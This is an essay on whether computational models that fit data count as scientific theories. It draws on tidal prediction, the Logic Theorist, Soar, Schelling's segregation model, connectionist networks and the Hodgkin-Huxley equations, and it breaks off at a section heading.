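# Whether a Computational Model That Reproduces Existing Data Is a Theory or a Source of Hypotheses

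## What it means for a model to reproduce data

A computational model is a program whose rules or equations represent some part of the world and whose outputs people can compare with observations. A model reproduces data when its outputs agree with existing measurements closely enough for the purpose at hand. Philosophers of science have not settled what such agreement establishes, a question that predates computers. This is partly because scientists use "theory" and "model" in several senses, and partly because "reproduces the data" covers achievements that differ greatly in difficulty.

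### Ten days of tides

Reading the water level at a harbour every hour for ten days gives 240 heights. The readings could come from the tidal record for Bombay from 1 to 14 January 1884, which the American Mathematical Society's *Fourier Analysis of Ocean Tides II* takes as its problem. At least three quite different things can reproduce these heights.

One is the table of heights itself. Look up an hour and it gives the height at that hour, without error.

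Another is a sum of cosines, the standard tool of tide forecasting since William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, developed the method in 1867:

h(t) = h₀ + A₁ cos(ω₁t − φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t − φ₂) + …

Here h(t) is the height at time t and h₀ the mean level. Each cosine rises and falls with its own frequency ω, amplitude A (the most it can add to the height) and phase φ (which fixes when it peaks). The frequencies come from astronomy. The largest cosine in most waters has a period of 12.42 hours, half the time the moon takes to return overhead. NOC Innovations' *What are harmonic constituents?* lists another with a period of exactly 12 hours, half a solar day. The amplitudes and phases come from the harbour's record. Parker's *Tidal Analysis and Prediction* (2007), a manual for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, describes a brass machine that produced the American tide tables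 from 1912 until 1966 by adding 37 such cosines, which required working out 74 amplitudes and phases for every harbour.

The remaining candidate is a gravitational theory. Isaac Newton explained the tides by the pull of the moon and the sun, which is stronger on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. This explanation alone doesn't give tide heights for Bombay. To calculate them, a modeller writes equations for the motion of water, enters the basin's length, width and depth, and drives the model with the tide at the basin's seaward edge. A good model will also reproduce the ten days of heights.

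The three differ on the eleventh day. The table has no row for it. The cosines give a height for any hour, but ten days of readings are a poor basis for fitting them. The 12.42-hour and 12-hour cosines drift in and out of step over about 14.8 days, the cycle behind large spring tides and small neap tides, and ten days cover only two-thirds of it. If the readings contain any noise, many ways of dividing the height between those two cosines fit the record almost equally well but predict different heights afterward. Parker warns that slow errors of this type can matter even with 15 or 29 days of data, because some of the other cosines are even closer in frequency. Even so, a month of readings is usually enough to forecast the tide at that one spot quite accurately for years ahead.

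The cosines fitted to Bombay's tides can't be used at another harbour because their amplitudes and phases are specific to Bombay. An analyst must repeat the whole calculation for each port, according to an American Mathematical Society account of the arithmetic. The physical model needs a new basin and a new driving tide for each harbour, but its equations stay the same, and it can forecast tides at thousands of places, including places without a tide gauge.

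If the moon were a tenth closer to the Earth, its tide-raising force, which varies with the inverse cube of the distance, would be about 37 per cent greater. The moon would also orbit faster, lengthening the main tidal period from 12.42 to about 12.50 hours. Anyone with Newton's theory could calculate both changes beforehand. The fitted amplitudes provide no way to do so, and the frequencies in the formula would be wrong.

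A mild version of this happens with real tides. The tilt of the moon's orbit to the equator varies over a cycle of 18.6 years, and the range of the tide varies with it by roughly 5 to 10 per cent. Forecasters with a single year of data correct for this variation using factors derived from theory. In *Harmonic Tidal Analyses of Long Time Series*, a study of 38 years of tides at Victoria, forecasts from one fit to 19 years of readings were only slightly better than those from the averages of 19 one-year fits that relied on the correction, so the theory had described the slow change about as well as direct observation of a whole cycle.

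The cosines are still a good forecasting tool for the place where they were fitted. They leave out the physics of the water, yet according to Parker, physical models are still rarely as accurate as a well-done cosine fit at a place with a long record. People also forecast tides long before they could explain them. The two earliest tide tables yet found, for the Tsientang River in China and for London Bridge, date from 1056 and the early 1200s, centuries before Newton. Someone with only the amplitudes and phases for Bombay could work out when to bring a ship in without knowing why the water rises.

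### Four grades of agreement

The example yields four grades of agreement, which differ in how the data relate to the building of the model.

A model most easily agrees with the data used to fit it. The modeler chose the amplitudes and phases because they brought the curve close to the record, so the match is partly a result of that choice. Philosophers call this accommodation.

It is harder to match held-out data, which are of the same kind as the fitting data but which the modeller set aside. For example, a modeller could fit the cosines to the first ten days at Bombay and compare them with the last four. Success is some evidence against overfitting, the fitting of accidents peculiar to one sample. It also counts as prediction, in the sense of agreement with data that nobody used in building the model, even though the heights date from 1884 and anyone could have looked them up. Iowa State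 University's *Empirical Validation and Verification* likewise distinguishes in-sample fitting from forecasts of withheld data. Troitzsch's *Validating Simulation Models* reports a scheme by the systems theorist Bernard Zeigler that draws the line by date instead: a model has "replicative" validity if it matches data already acquired, and "predictive" validity if it matches data before anyone has acquired them. Matching an old record that the modeller never opened is therefore prediction in the first sense but only replication in Zeigler's. Whether prediction in either sense supports a model more than accommodation does is disputed.

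Transfer is a model's accuracy in situations of a different kind from those that produced the data it was fitted to. The other harbour is one such situation, and the same harbour in another season can be a less obvious one. High river flow reduces the range of the tide, and Parker points out that cosines fitted to a record from such a period will underestimate high waters during the rest of the year. A modeller who held out every fifth day of the flood for testing would not have noticed the problem. Recognising the flood as a different kind of situation takes some knowledge of rivers, because the recorded heights alone do not identify it as one. In *Testing ecological models*, the ecologist Edward Rykiel (1996) uses "qualification" to mean finding out, case by case, how far beyond its first tests a model remains usable.

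The most demanding grade is reproducing the results of interventions, in which somebody changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Dredging a harbour changes its depth, and with it the range and timing of the tide. A physical model of the basin predicts the new tide, while the fitted cosines still give the old one. An intervention also differs from the same situation arising on its own. *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning* (Norelli, Votsis and Williamson, 2025) uses a stock example in which cloud affects both whether people run a garden sprinkler and whether it rains, and the sprinkler and the rain both wet the grass. If people tend to leave the sprinkler off under cloud, finding it off is a sign of rain, unless someone switched it off as an experiment. A model that contains only the correlations can therefore predict correctly, day after day, whether the grass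 is wet and still be wrong about the effect of switching the sprinkler on or off.

These grades are not strictly ordered. A basin model with coarse depth soundings may predict held-out heights less accurately than the cosines but predict the effects of dredging better. Zeigler had a further category, structural validity, for a model that produces its behaviour in the way the real system does. Calling a model structurally valid is a claim about its mechanism, meaning the parts, activities and organisation that produce a phenomenon. Comparing outputs cannot measure this directly.

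### Theories, models and free parameters

A theory is a general claim about how some part of the world works, and it rules out some observations. Newton's account of the tides, for example, rules out high tides whose timing is unrelated to the moon. A hypothesis is also a claim, but it can be as narrow as the prediction that dredging a particular channel will make high tide arrive ten minutes earlier. A model represents something, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls its "target system", and people use it to work out what that system does or would do. The model by itself is not a claim. A simulation is a run of a computational model, although the same encyclopedia's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) also records a broader usage that includes choosing the model and interpreting its results.

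A free parameter is a number in a model that the underlying theory does not fix and that modelers set from data. In the tidal formula, astronomy fixes the frequencies, but the amplitudes and phases are free parameters. Calibration, which climate scientists call tuning, means setting free parameters so that the model's output matches known data.

The same vocabulary also applies to models made of rules about people. Troitzsch describes a simulation of about 150 grammar schools in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, where in 1950 most staffs were either largely male or largely female and by the early 1970s most were mixed. The model assumes that men and women are equally likely, overall, to replace teachers who leave, that men stay in their posts about twice as long as women, and that a school's chance of receiving a new woman rises exponentially with the share of women it already has.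 A free parameter, κ, determines how steeply that chance rises. With κ at 0.5 the simulated schools mix much as the real ones did, and with κ above 1 they would have stayed segregated.

Troitzsch calls the result a nice prediction, or at least a retrodiction, but a poor explanation. The model matched the record, but officials did not assign teachers by drawing random numbers. School staffs came to include both men and women because schools came to teach boys and girls together, which happened because most small towns could not afford separate schools. The model includes neither pupils nor town budgets.

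### Two accounts of what a theory is

Philosophers have two main accounts of what sort of thing a theory is, and a fitted model looks rather different under each.

On the statement account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* (2015) calls the syntactic view, a theory is a set of statements. Logical empiricists such as Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel developed it in the twentieth century. The theory's axioms and laws are stated in theoretical terms, and further sentences link those terms to things one can measure. For example, a rule might equate V in the gas law PV = nRT with the measured volume of a glass container. A fitted model ranks low in this scheme. The cosine formula for Bombay, numbers included, is a statement about one harbour, and it may follow from a theory together with facts about the place or may only summarise readings. A program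 becomes a statement only when someone spells out what it is meant to assert. Critics objected that the account ties a theory to its wording, so a program translated into another programming language would express a new theory. *What's wrong with the semantic conception of scientific theories* replies that adherents can count equivalent formulations as one theory.

On the model-based account, or semantic view, a theory is a family of models together with a claim that they resemble the world. Ronald Giere's version, in *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, suits computational models well. For Giere, making a model means defining a type of system, which is not yet a claim about the world. *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality* (Giere 2004) uses the example of a weight on a spring. The equation F = −kx defines an abstract oscillator, and adding that x is the displacement of a weight on a spring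 still gives only an abstract spring. A person makes a testable claim by picking out a real spring and saying that its motion agrees with the calculation. Giere calls such a claim a theoretical hypothesis and reserves "theory" for a more general claim of the same form, that one or more kinds of system fit a given type of model. On this account, the fitted program for Bombay is neither true nor false. "The tide at Bombay behaves like this" is a hypothesis, and "tides in harbours behave like this" would be a theory, though a false one if the amplitudes came from Bombay. Giere counts geological models of the Earth as fully scientific although they apply to a single object, so narrow scope does not count against a model.

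The two accounts differ less than their advocates supposed. *What's wrong with the semantic conception of scientific theories* stresses that nobody can believe or reject a family of models on its own, and the claim that links the family to the world is a statement like any other. Both accounts therefore imply much the same thing about a model that fits its data. Whether there is a theory depends on what someone uses the model to claim and how general that claim is, not on how well the model fits.

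People who address the question directly give three answers, and some replace it with a different question. Some hold that a working model is a theory, if perhaps a modest one. Norelli and colleagues, for example, count models built from data as low-level theories, provided they represent, generalise and explain. Others hold that reproducing data does not make a model a theory, since the model may still be what the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, quoted by Giere, called "a mere formula of observed facts". Others treat the model as a source of hypotheses. The ecologist Richard Levins, quoted by Rykiel, wrote in 1966 that a model's worth lies in generating "good testable hypotheses relevant to important problems". Rykiel, writing about validation, instead asks whether a model is good enough for its stated use.

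## The view that a working model is a theory

The best-known defence of this view comes from psychology. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) offered a computer program as an explanation of how people do tasks such as proving a theorem. They wrote that the explanation of a piece of behaviour is "a program of primitive information processes that generates this behavior", where a primitive process is an exactly defined elementary operation on symbols held in a memory. In their view, a program describes a problem solver in the way a differential equation describes an electrical circuit, and the computer only works out what the program implies. They did not intend a loose comparison between brains and computers.

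They and later psychologists argued that a theory stated in words has gaps its author does not notice. A program with gaps will not run, so writing a working program forces the theorist to fill them, a benefit psychologists call completeness. If the program then produces the behaviour, its assumptions are enough to produce it, a property called sufficiency. An account that is both complete and sufficient would seem to be a theory of the behaviour.

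### The Logic Theorist

The program, called the Logic Theorist, found proofs in elementary symbolic logic, which its makers rated about as hard as school geometry. They gave it the axioms of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, then the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in their printed order. The program stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, about half of them in less than a minute each.

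Newell and colleagues then erased the stored theorems and gave the program one of the later ones, Theorem 2.12, on its own. The program failed, though it had proved the theorem in about ten seconds in the first run. When they put a single earlier theorem back as a hint, it succeeded, but it needed fifteen minutes and three steps instead of one. They argued that people learning logic depend on hints and stepping stones in much the same way.

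But they put most weight on the fact that the program worked. They knew the standard caution that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process", but answered that mechanisms sufficient to produce a behaviour are strong evidence for the theory containing them, especially when rival theories cannot do as much. The only fully specified rival in 1958 was an exhaustive search, which would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

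This answer depends heavily on the lack of competitors, and other mechanisms may also suffice. Newell and colleagues also had no human results on the same problems, so they could compare only general features of problem solving that psychologists had already described. But they had not fitted the program to human data. They had built in methods that they believed people use, so the agreement is somewhere between accommodation and prediction.

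### Completeness

Cognitive dissonance theory holds that people change their attitudes when these clash with how they have behaved. *From work stress to disease* uses it to illustrate what a theory in words can leave out, such as whether attitudes shift at a constant speed or quickly at first before levelling off. A programmer has to choose between the two before running a model of the theory, even though a psychologist can teach it for years without choosing.

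Coltheart, in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, describes this as the first thing any theorist learns from turning a theory into a program. Diagrams have the same problem. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) complained that his colleagues' flow diagrams of the stages of thought could not perform the tasks they were supposed to explain. They lacked a control structure, the part of a program that determines which operation comes next. Without one, a psychologist can always suggest another way a person might have done the task, and disputes never end.

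*How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science* (Guest and Martin, 2021) gives the fullest recent statement of the point and illustrates it with an order for pizza. A pizzeria offers two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza, and the customer wants as much food as possible. The single pizza is the better choice, at about 254 square inches to the pair's 226. This surprises many people because they compare the number of pizzas, even though they know the formula for the area of a circle.

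Guest and Martin write the decision in three forms. The first is a verbal description in which the customer picks the option with more food. The second is a formula that gives the food in an order of N equal pizzas of radius R as N × πR². The third is a few lines of code. While writing the code, they notice that the formula covers only pizzas of the same size. They leave the verbal description unchanged but replace the formula with a sum over the separate pizzas, so that a customer can also compare an order of one 11-inch and one 13-inch pizza with a single 18-inch pizza.

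The pizza example shows that people can agree on the words, and even on the formula, while reasoning from different models. It does little to show that anyone needs a computer, since the question can be answered by hand. But once the model is in code, anyone who disagrees can find the line they dispute. A customer who cares mostly about crust can change the definition of food and run the code again. Guest and Martin call this "open theory" and want psychologists to practise it alongside open data. *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* goes further, arguing that verbal theories of the mind bring real progress only if someone eventually specifies them well enough to program.

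### Sufficiency

A successful run of a model is most useful for answering the claim that a theory could not possibly work. For example, Coltheart had argued since 1978 that no single procedure could read aloud both irregular words such as "pint" and made-up ones such as "zint". He thought readers need two routes from print to speech because they look up "pint" in a mental store of known words but work out "zint" from general spelling rules. The psychologists Plaut and McClelland then reported that they had trained a neural network to read both kinds correctly by one procedure.

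Coltheart accepted that if they were right, the argument from impossibility would no longer hold, and psychologists would have to find predictions on which the two theories disagreed and test them on human readers. He also held that a program that performs a task shows only that its procedure is one of the candidates for how people perform it. This is much weaker than the "strong confirmatory evidence" that Newell and colleagues had claimed. It is also the safer reading, because running the program establishes that its assumptions can produce the behaviour, but showing that people work that way requires evidence about people.

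### One program for the whole mind

Newell came to think that separate programs for separate tasks were too easy to write. His example was Atkinson and Shiffrin's 1968 model of memory, which he admired. It matched results from several tasks with quantitative precision, but it had no control structure, so the modellers had to supply a different one for each task and could choose whatever worked.

He suggested several remedies in the 1973 paper. One was to build complete models that carry out the experimental task. Another was to take a single complex task, such as chess, and explain all of it. As a partial example, he cited Donald Dansereau's thesis on how people multiply numbers like 17 and 638 in their heads. The simulation had half a dozen or more free parameters, including the times for moving items in and out of memory, but Dansereau measured them in separate small experiments rather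 than adjusting them to fit the multiplication times. The most ambitious remedy was a single program that would read the instructions for many different experiments and perform them all.

This became the call for unified theories of cognition, the title of Newell's 1990 book. In it he wrote, "It is one mind that minds them all" (quoted in *Unified Theories of Cognition: Newell's Vision after 25 Years*). His example was Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed set of memories and processes on which a modeller builds programs for particular tasks. *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992) lists what he used Soar to explain, including typing, learning a skill through practice, logical puzzles, understanding sentences and how children's reasoning about a balance beam develops. He offered Soar as one candidate for such a theory and expected others.

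Unification addresses a weakness in the argument from completeness. A theorist can fill the gaps in a program for one task with convenient guesses, but if the same program must also explain other tasks, a guess that suits typing may spoil the account of logical puzzles. This helps only if the common program constrains the separate ones, and critics were not convinced that Soar did. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) judged Soar an impressive body of research but "ill specified" as a psychological theory, and concluded that it did not stand up to empirical testing as a unified theory.

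Guest and Martin, who support modelling, class Soar as a framework, a set of building blocks from which people make theories, and not as a theory itself. They say that nobody can evaluate ACT-R, a similar architecture, directly against data and that it is perhaps "in some sense unfalsifiable". If a theory has to rule some observations out, this is a serious problem for the program-as-theory view, because an architecture that can run a model of almost any behaviour may rule out very little until someone specifies the model.

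### Growing a pattern

Social scientists have their own version of this view. Joshua Epstein, who models societies as collections of simulated individuals, argued in the 1990s that a social pattern remains unexplained until someone has "grown" it, meaning produced it in a simulation of individuals following plausible rules. For Epstein, an explanation has to show how people could arrive at the pattern, so proving that nobody would want to leave it once it existed isn't enough.

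Such simulations are usually agent-based. The modeller gives each individual a rule for responding to its surroundings and writes no equation for the population as a whole. The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model, which a small board is enough to illustrate.

In one example, a board of sixteen cells has six X households, six O households and four vacant cells. A household's neighbours are the households in the cells touching its own, including diagonally. A household stays if at least half its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest vacant cell where that would be true, with distance counted in steps along rows and columns. The program goes through the cells from left to right, row by row from the top.

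```
Start        After 3 moves    After 8 moves

X O X O      O O X .          O O X .
O . . X      O X . X          O . X X
X . . O      X . . O          . O X X
O X O X      O X O X          O O . X
```

Each household that settles changes the count for others. At the start, the X in the top left corner has two neighbours, both O. It moves one cell diagonally towards the centre, where two of its four neighbours are X. The O next to the old corner has only one O among its three neighbours, so it takes the corner. The O in the top right then moves two cells left, into the cell that has just become free. These three moves leave the first X in a minority again, with two X neighbours out of five, so it moves one cell to the right.

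After eight moves every household is content, with the Os in the two left columns of the board and the Xs in the two right ones. The average share of a household's neighbours who are of its own kind has risen from 22 to 81 per cent, although no household required more than 50.

The same starting board does not split if households require only a third of their neighbours to be like themselves. It settles after four moves with the two kinds still alternating, and the average is 48 per cent. Other boards behave differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Schelling found segregated boards under mild as well as strong preferences.

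Households that would accept an evenly mixed street can still produce a sharply divided city, so the division doesn't show that residents insist on living among their own kind. This simple model again demonstrates sufficiency, but it gives no evidence that any particular city divided in this way. Epstein accepted this limit. He held that a model must grow a pattern to explain it, but that growing the pattern does not guarantee an explanation, since absurd rules can sometimes grow the right pattern. Troitzsch's grammar schools, staffed by random draw, are an example.

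The board also illustrates completeness. The instruction "moves to the nearest acceptable vacancy" would be incomplete if a diagonal step counted as one step. The O in the top right corner would then have two acceptable vacancies at the same distance, and the program would need another rule to choose between them. Few people would think of this before writing the code.

### Details that nobody believes

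A working model has to settle every detail, including some that aren't meant to describe the thing it models. The Logic Theorist ran on the RAND Corporation's JOHNNIAC computer, which had a fast memory of 4,096 words of 40 binary digits each, but nobody supposed that a student of logic had the same memory. Newell and colleagues said that many details of the program would not correspond to anything in people, and that they had chosen its elementary processes partly for convenience. Similarly, a simulation that advances in steps of ten minutes has a step size that no one attributes to the world. Such details can still affect the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that running the same algorithm in another language, or with another compiler (the software that translates code into machine instructions), can often give different results.

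If the program is the theory, all these details belong to the theory, and most of them are false. According to Coltheart, they get in when an impatient modeller settles open questions by what is easy to compute, using "hacks rather than facts". The modeller then assumes that the program succeeds because of the parts that came from the theory. This may be true, but a successful run can't show it, because the program was also using the hacks.

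Some philosophers object on more formal grounds. Rapaport (2010), in *Are Computer Programs Scientific Theories?*, describes a former student who had not formalised her theory of belief revision but had an algorithm that performed it, and remarks that some would call the algorithm her theory. James Moor and Paul Thagard disagree, arguing that a program fits neither the statement account of theories nor the model-based one. A typical program consists of commands, which are neither true nor false. This objection is easier to meet, because Newell and colleagues also claimed that their program's behaviour could be used to predict the behaviour of certain people given the same problem, and that claim can be false. On this reply, however, the theory is what someone claims using the program rather than the program itself.

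Cooper and Guest (2014), in *Implementations are not specifications*, deal with the unwanted details in a similar way. Responding to a call for modellers to make their programs easier to obtain and use, they agreed that models should be freely available but warned that a program usually contains implementation assumptions as well as a theory. The specification describes, in words, mathematics or diagrams, what any program for the theory must do, and the implementation is one program that does it. JOHNNIAC's memory belongs to the implementation, so criticisms of it don't apply to the theory.

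On Schelling's board, the rule about neighbours belongs in the specification, while the order in which households move looks like an implementation detail. If the program starts from the last cell and works backwards, the board splits just as sharply, with the Xs on the left and the Os on the right. If it works column by column, the Os end up at the top and the Xs at the bottom. The order therefore affects where the groups live but, in these three cases at least, not whether they separate. Changing the required share of like neighbours from a half to a third did prevent the separation. Checks like these help distinguish the specification from its implementation. Without them, a modeller could call any inconvenient detail an implementation assumption after the fact.

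A stricter check is to have someone else write the program again from the specification. In *Replicability or reproducibility?*, Miłkowski, Hensel and Hohol (2018) call a model replicable if others can get the same output from the original code and data, and reproducible if they can recreate the model without the original code. Only reproducing a model shows that its published description contains everything that matters. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* reports that the original description of the "hub-and-spoke" model, a neural network, gave too little detail for anyone to rebuild it, and calls this "more the rule than the exception".

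The reply keeps the false details out of the theory but gives up the original claim, because the theory is now the specification, and the program is a way of finding out what the specification implies. This weakens both arguments for the view. Writing the program forced the modeller to fill every gap, but the gaps filled with hacks are still gaps in the theory. The program produced the behaviour with those hacks included, so the specification can be called sufficient only if there is some reason to think that other programs written from it would also produce the behaviour.

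Many modellers seem to accept the weaker position. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes computational models as formalising existing learning theories mathematically, which reveals hidden assumptions and gaps in those theories. A psychologist who insists that the program itself is the theory avoids these difficulties but has to accept that every change to the code makes a new theory. Soar's developers have added reinforcement learning, two more kinds of long-term memory and a visual system since the early 1980s, but *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) still presents it as an attempt to embody a unified theory of cognition.

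## The view that reproducing data does not make a model a theory

Modellers who treat the specification as the theory assume that someone has written a specification, but often nobody has written one for a trained neural network. A learning procedure sets most of the network's numbers, and the modeller may not know what any particular number stands for. Such networks spread through psychology in the 1980s under the name of connectionism. They matched much of human behaviour, but some psychologists objected that this did not make them theories.

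### Parts that stand for nothing

A connectionist network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, gives an example with two input units (A and B), two "hidden" units (C and D) and one output unit (E):

```
A to C  0.5      B to C  0.3      C to E  1.5
A to D  0.4      B to D  0.2      D to E  0.8
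```

Each unit multiplies each value it receives by the weight on that connection and adds up the results. E turns on if its total is more than 1.0. With A on and B off, C has the value 0.5 and D has 0.4, so E receives 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.07 and turns on. With both inputs on, E receives 1.68. With A off, it never receives more than 0.61. The network therefore reproduces the simple rule that E is on exactly when A is on.

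It is hard to say what D contributes to this rule. Without D, the output would come on only when both A and B were on, but nothing in the rule corresponds to D. A single connection from A to E with a weight of 1.1 would produce the same outputs without any hidden units. The networks psychologists use have dozens or hundreds of units, and their weights usually start at random values, which a learning rule adjusts until the outputs are correct.

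Green, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (1998), contrasts connectionist networks with theories in which every unobservable part has a specific function. Mendel never saw a gene, but each gene he proposed accounted for a particular trait. A linguist can justify a rule that attaches nouns to noun phrases because the model produces ungrammatical sentences without it. A modeller asked to justify unit 123 of a network could probably say only that the network would do about as well without it. And if a network of 326 units matches people's behaviour, nobody concludes that the mind contains 326 of anything, since 325 or 350 units might have worked too.

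Green imagines a historian who trains a network with 72 hidden units on past uprisings. The inputs describe the economy, public morale and the political ideas of the time, and the outputs are results such as revolution or suppression. Although the network gets the cases right, Green thinks the historian has learned very little about revolutions, because the hidden units don't correspond to leaders, parties or anything else in history.

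The psychologist Michael McCloskey had similarly argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help people develop theories. According to Green, McCloskey compared networks to laboratory animals, since a researcher can damage or retrain a network in ways that would be impossible with a person, and then apply the findings to people. Green objects that biologists have reasons to generalise from rats to humans, such as shared physiology and evolutionary history, and that nobody has comparable reasons for networks. This objection seems right about generalising from a network to people, but a researcher could still study the network to find out why it works.

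Connectionists could answer that the units represent neurons. Green would accept this as a real theory, but few of them wanted to commit to it. In most networks, a unit can excite some of its neighbours and inhibit others, and the networks seemed to depend on this. The neuroscientists Crick and Asanuma had pointed out in 1986 that few neurons in the mammalian brain do both.

### Theory in the principles

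Mark Seidenberg, who helped build a well-known network model of reading, accepted in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) that people can use networks as little more than a statistical tool for analysing complicated data. But he thought connectionism could also supply a small set of general principles that apply across many domains. These principles, rather than any one network, would support theories that explain behaviour instead of only describing it. A network would then illustrate what the principles imply for one task. McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, had given modelling much the same role.

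In *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, a reply to Green, Goldsmith (1998) lists some of the claims Seidenberg had in mind. The reading network that Seidenberg and McClelland published in 1989 has no stored list of words, and it uses one process for regular, irregular and made-up words. A psychologist can state both claims without mentioning the network's units, and both can be false. Coltheart's two-route account of reading contradicts them. Goldsmith adds that scientists, not models, put forward theories, so Green was wrong to look for a theory in the units.

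Goldsmith's best example concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. Patients misread some words as words that look similar and others as words with related meanings. For example, they might read "cat" as "cot" or as "dog". Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a trained network and found that it made both kinds of error. David Plaut and Shallice then varied the number and arrangement of the units, the training procedure, the definition of the task and the way they scored the damaged network. These changes hardly affected the pattern of errors. All the versions had "stable attractors" in common, meaning that activity starting near the pattern for a familiar word's meaning tended to settle into that pattern.

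This deals with unit 123, because the theory is about attractors and doesn't mention individual units. It also shows that modellers can sometimes find out which features of a network matter. But most of what McCloskey said still holds, since the theory is now a set of claims that people arrived at partly by studying networks. Hinton and Shallice's network had reproduced the patients' errors before anyone knew which of its features were responsible, and finding out took a further study that compared many versions of the network.

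How definite the principles are also matters. Green accepts that a successful network may confirm that some network of the same general type is at work, but he considers this too weak to have much scientific value. The claim about attractors is more definite, but it is about why these networks make errors, and patients may not make errors for the same reason.

### What a flexible model rules out

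Green suspected that networks succeeded partly because they had many adjustable connections. If a model could match any regular pattern of data, the fact that it matches the observed data is only weak evidence for it.

Suppose, in the example of the historian's network, that hunger had always calmed people instead of driving them to revolt. The historian could have trained the same 72 hidden units on that record and would probably have matched it just as well. But the theory that hunger causes revolutions would have been false, because it rules out such a world. Green appeals here to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should make "bold conjectures", claims that run a high risk of refutation.

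One reply is that a network stops being flexible once training ends, because its weights are then fixed and it gives one answer to each input, which can be wrong. Green himself had built such a network, LOGINET2. He trained it on 80 per cent of the standard transformations of propositional logic, such as turning "if p then q" into "not p or q", and it then got the remaining 20 per cent right without further training. It could have got them wrong, so its success is prediction rather than accommodation.

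The reply is correct, but if LOGINET2 had got the held-out cases wrong, Green could have changed the number of units or trained it for longer. The failure would have counted only against one set of weights, which nobody had proposed as a theory of logical reasoning. For a failure to count against anything more general, someone must have said beforehand what every network of that type can or can't do. Seidenberg's claim that a single process can read both "pint" and "zint" is general in this way, because it commits its supporters to explaining all the evidence on reading without a second route.

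Physics provides an unusually clear case because the right theory is known. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) describe neural networks that other researchers trained on orbits calculated from Newton's laws. The networks predicted orbits very accurately but failed on related physics problems. They hadn't recovered the underlying law, even though it was simple and had produced all the training data. Their accurate predictions therefore didn't mean that they contained Newton's theory. Serre and Pavlick have similar doubts about Centaur, a language model fitted to people's choices in psychology experiments.

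They also mention Ptolemy, whose system of circles moving on circles predicted the positions of the planets well although its account of the heavens was false. This is a different problem, because Ptolemy did have a theory. It put the Earth at rest near the centre of the planets' motions and ruled out a great deal. Accurate predictions can therefore come from a false theory as well as from a model that states no theory.

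The complaint about flexibility also applies to models other than neural networks. Guest and Martin made a similar one about ACT-R, whose parts do have names and functions. The complaint applies to some networks more than others, since they differ in what they can learn, and modellers can measure how flexible a model is.

### The mapping requirement and the nerve impulse

Some philosophers hold that even a transparent model that makes risky predictions explains a phenomenon only if it describes the mechanism that produces it. In a well-known 2011 version of this requirement, David Kaplan and Carl Craver said that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and that the mathematical dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. They allowed models to be incomplete and idealised, so not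 every variable needs a counterpart. The cosine formula for the tides at Bombay largely fails this requirement because, although its frequencies correspond to motions of the moon and the sun, nothing in it corresponds to the water or the sea bed.

The most disputed case is a set of equations for the nerve impulse, a brief reversal of the voltage across the membrane of a nerve fibre that travels along the fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, worked with the giant fibres of squid. They used a method called the voltage clamp, in which electronic equipment holds the voltage across the membrane constant while the experimenter measures the current. They described the total current I through a small area of membrane by the equation

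I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_l(V − V_l)

V is the voltage, measured from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which has a capacity C. The other terms are the currents carried by potassium ions, by sodium ions and by a small leak of other ions. Each g is a constant conductance, a measure of how easily that current can flow, and V_K, V_Na and V_l are the voltages at which the three currents stop. The remaining quantities, n, m and h, vary between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the potassium and sodium conductance is available at any moment. Each of them changes according to an equation of the form

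dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where the rates α and β depend on the voltage.

Hodgkin and Huxley obtained n, m and h by accommodation, fitting curves to the clamp measurements. The potassium conductance rises after a delay when the voltage changes but falls without one when the voltage returns to rest, and the fourth power of n reproduces this. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted the delay better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complication. To find how α and β depend on voltage, they plotted estimates from several fibres and chose simple formulas that ran through the points.

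They then calculated what an unclamped fibre would do. To find the speed of an impulse, they had to guess a value and work through the equations step by step. The calculated voltage went towards plus infinity if the guess was too low and minus infinity if it was too high, and returned to rest after the impulse only if the guess was right. For a fibre whose radius, internal resistance and membrane capacity they had measured, the calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, about 11 per cent below the measured speed of 21.2. They had not used any measurement of speed to fit the equations.

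The equations also gave roughly the right shape for the impulse and a period after it in which the fibre would not respond to a second shock. The calculated peak conductance of the membrane was between 31 and 53 thousandths of a mho per square centimetre, depending on the conditions, and Kenneth Cole and Howard Curtis had found an average of 40 in 1939. Some predictions were wrong, such as the calculated impulse exchanging too little sodium and too much potassium across the membrane, but the predictions are still very impressive for a fitted model.

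### What Hodgkin and Huxley claimed

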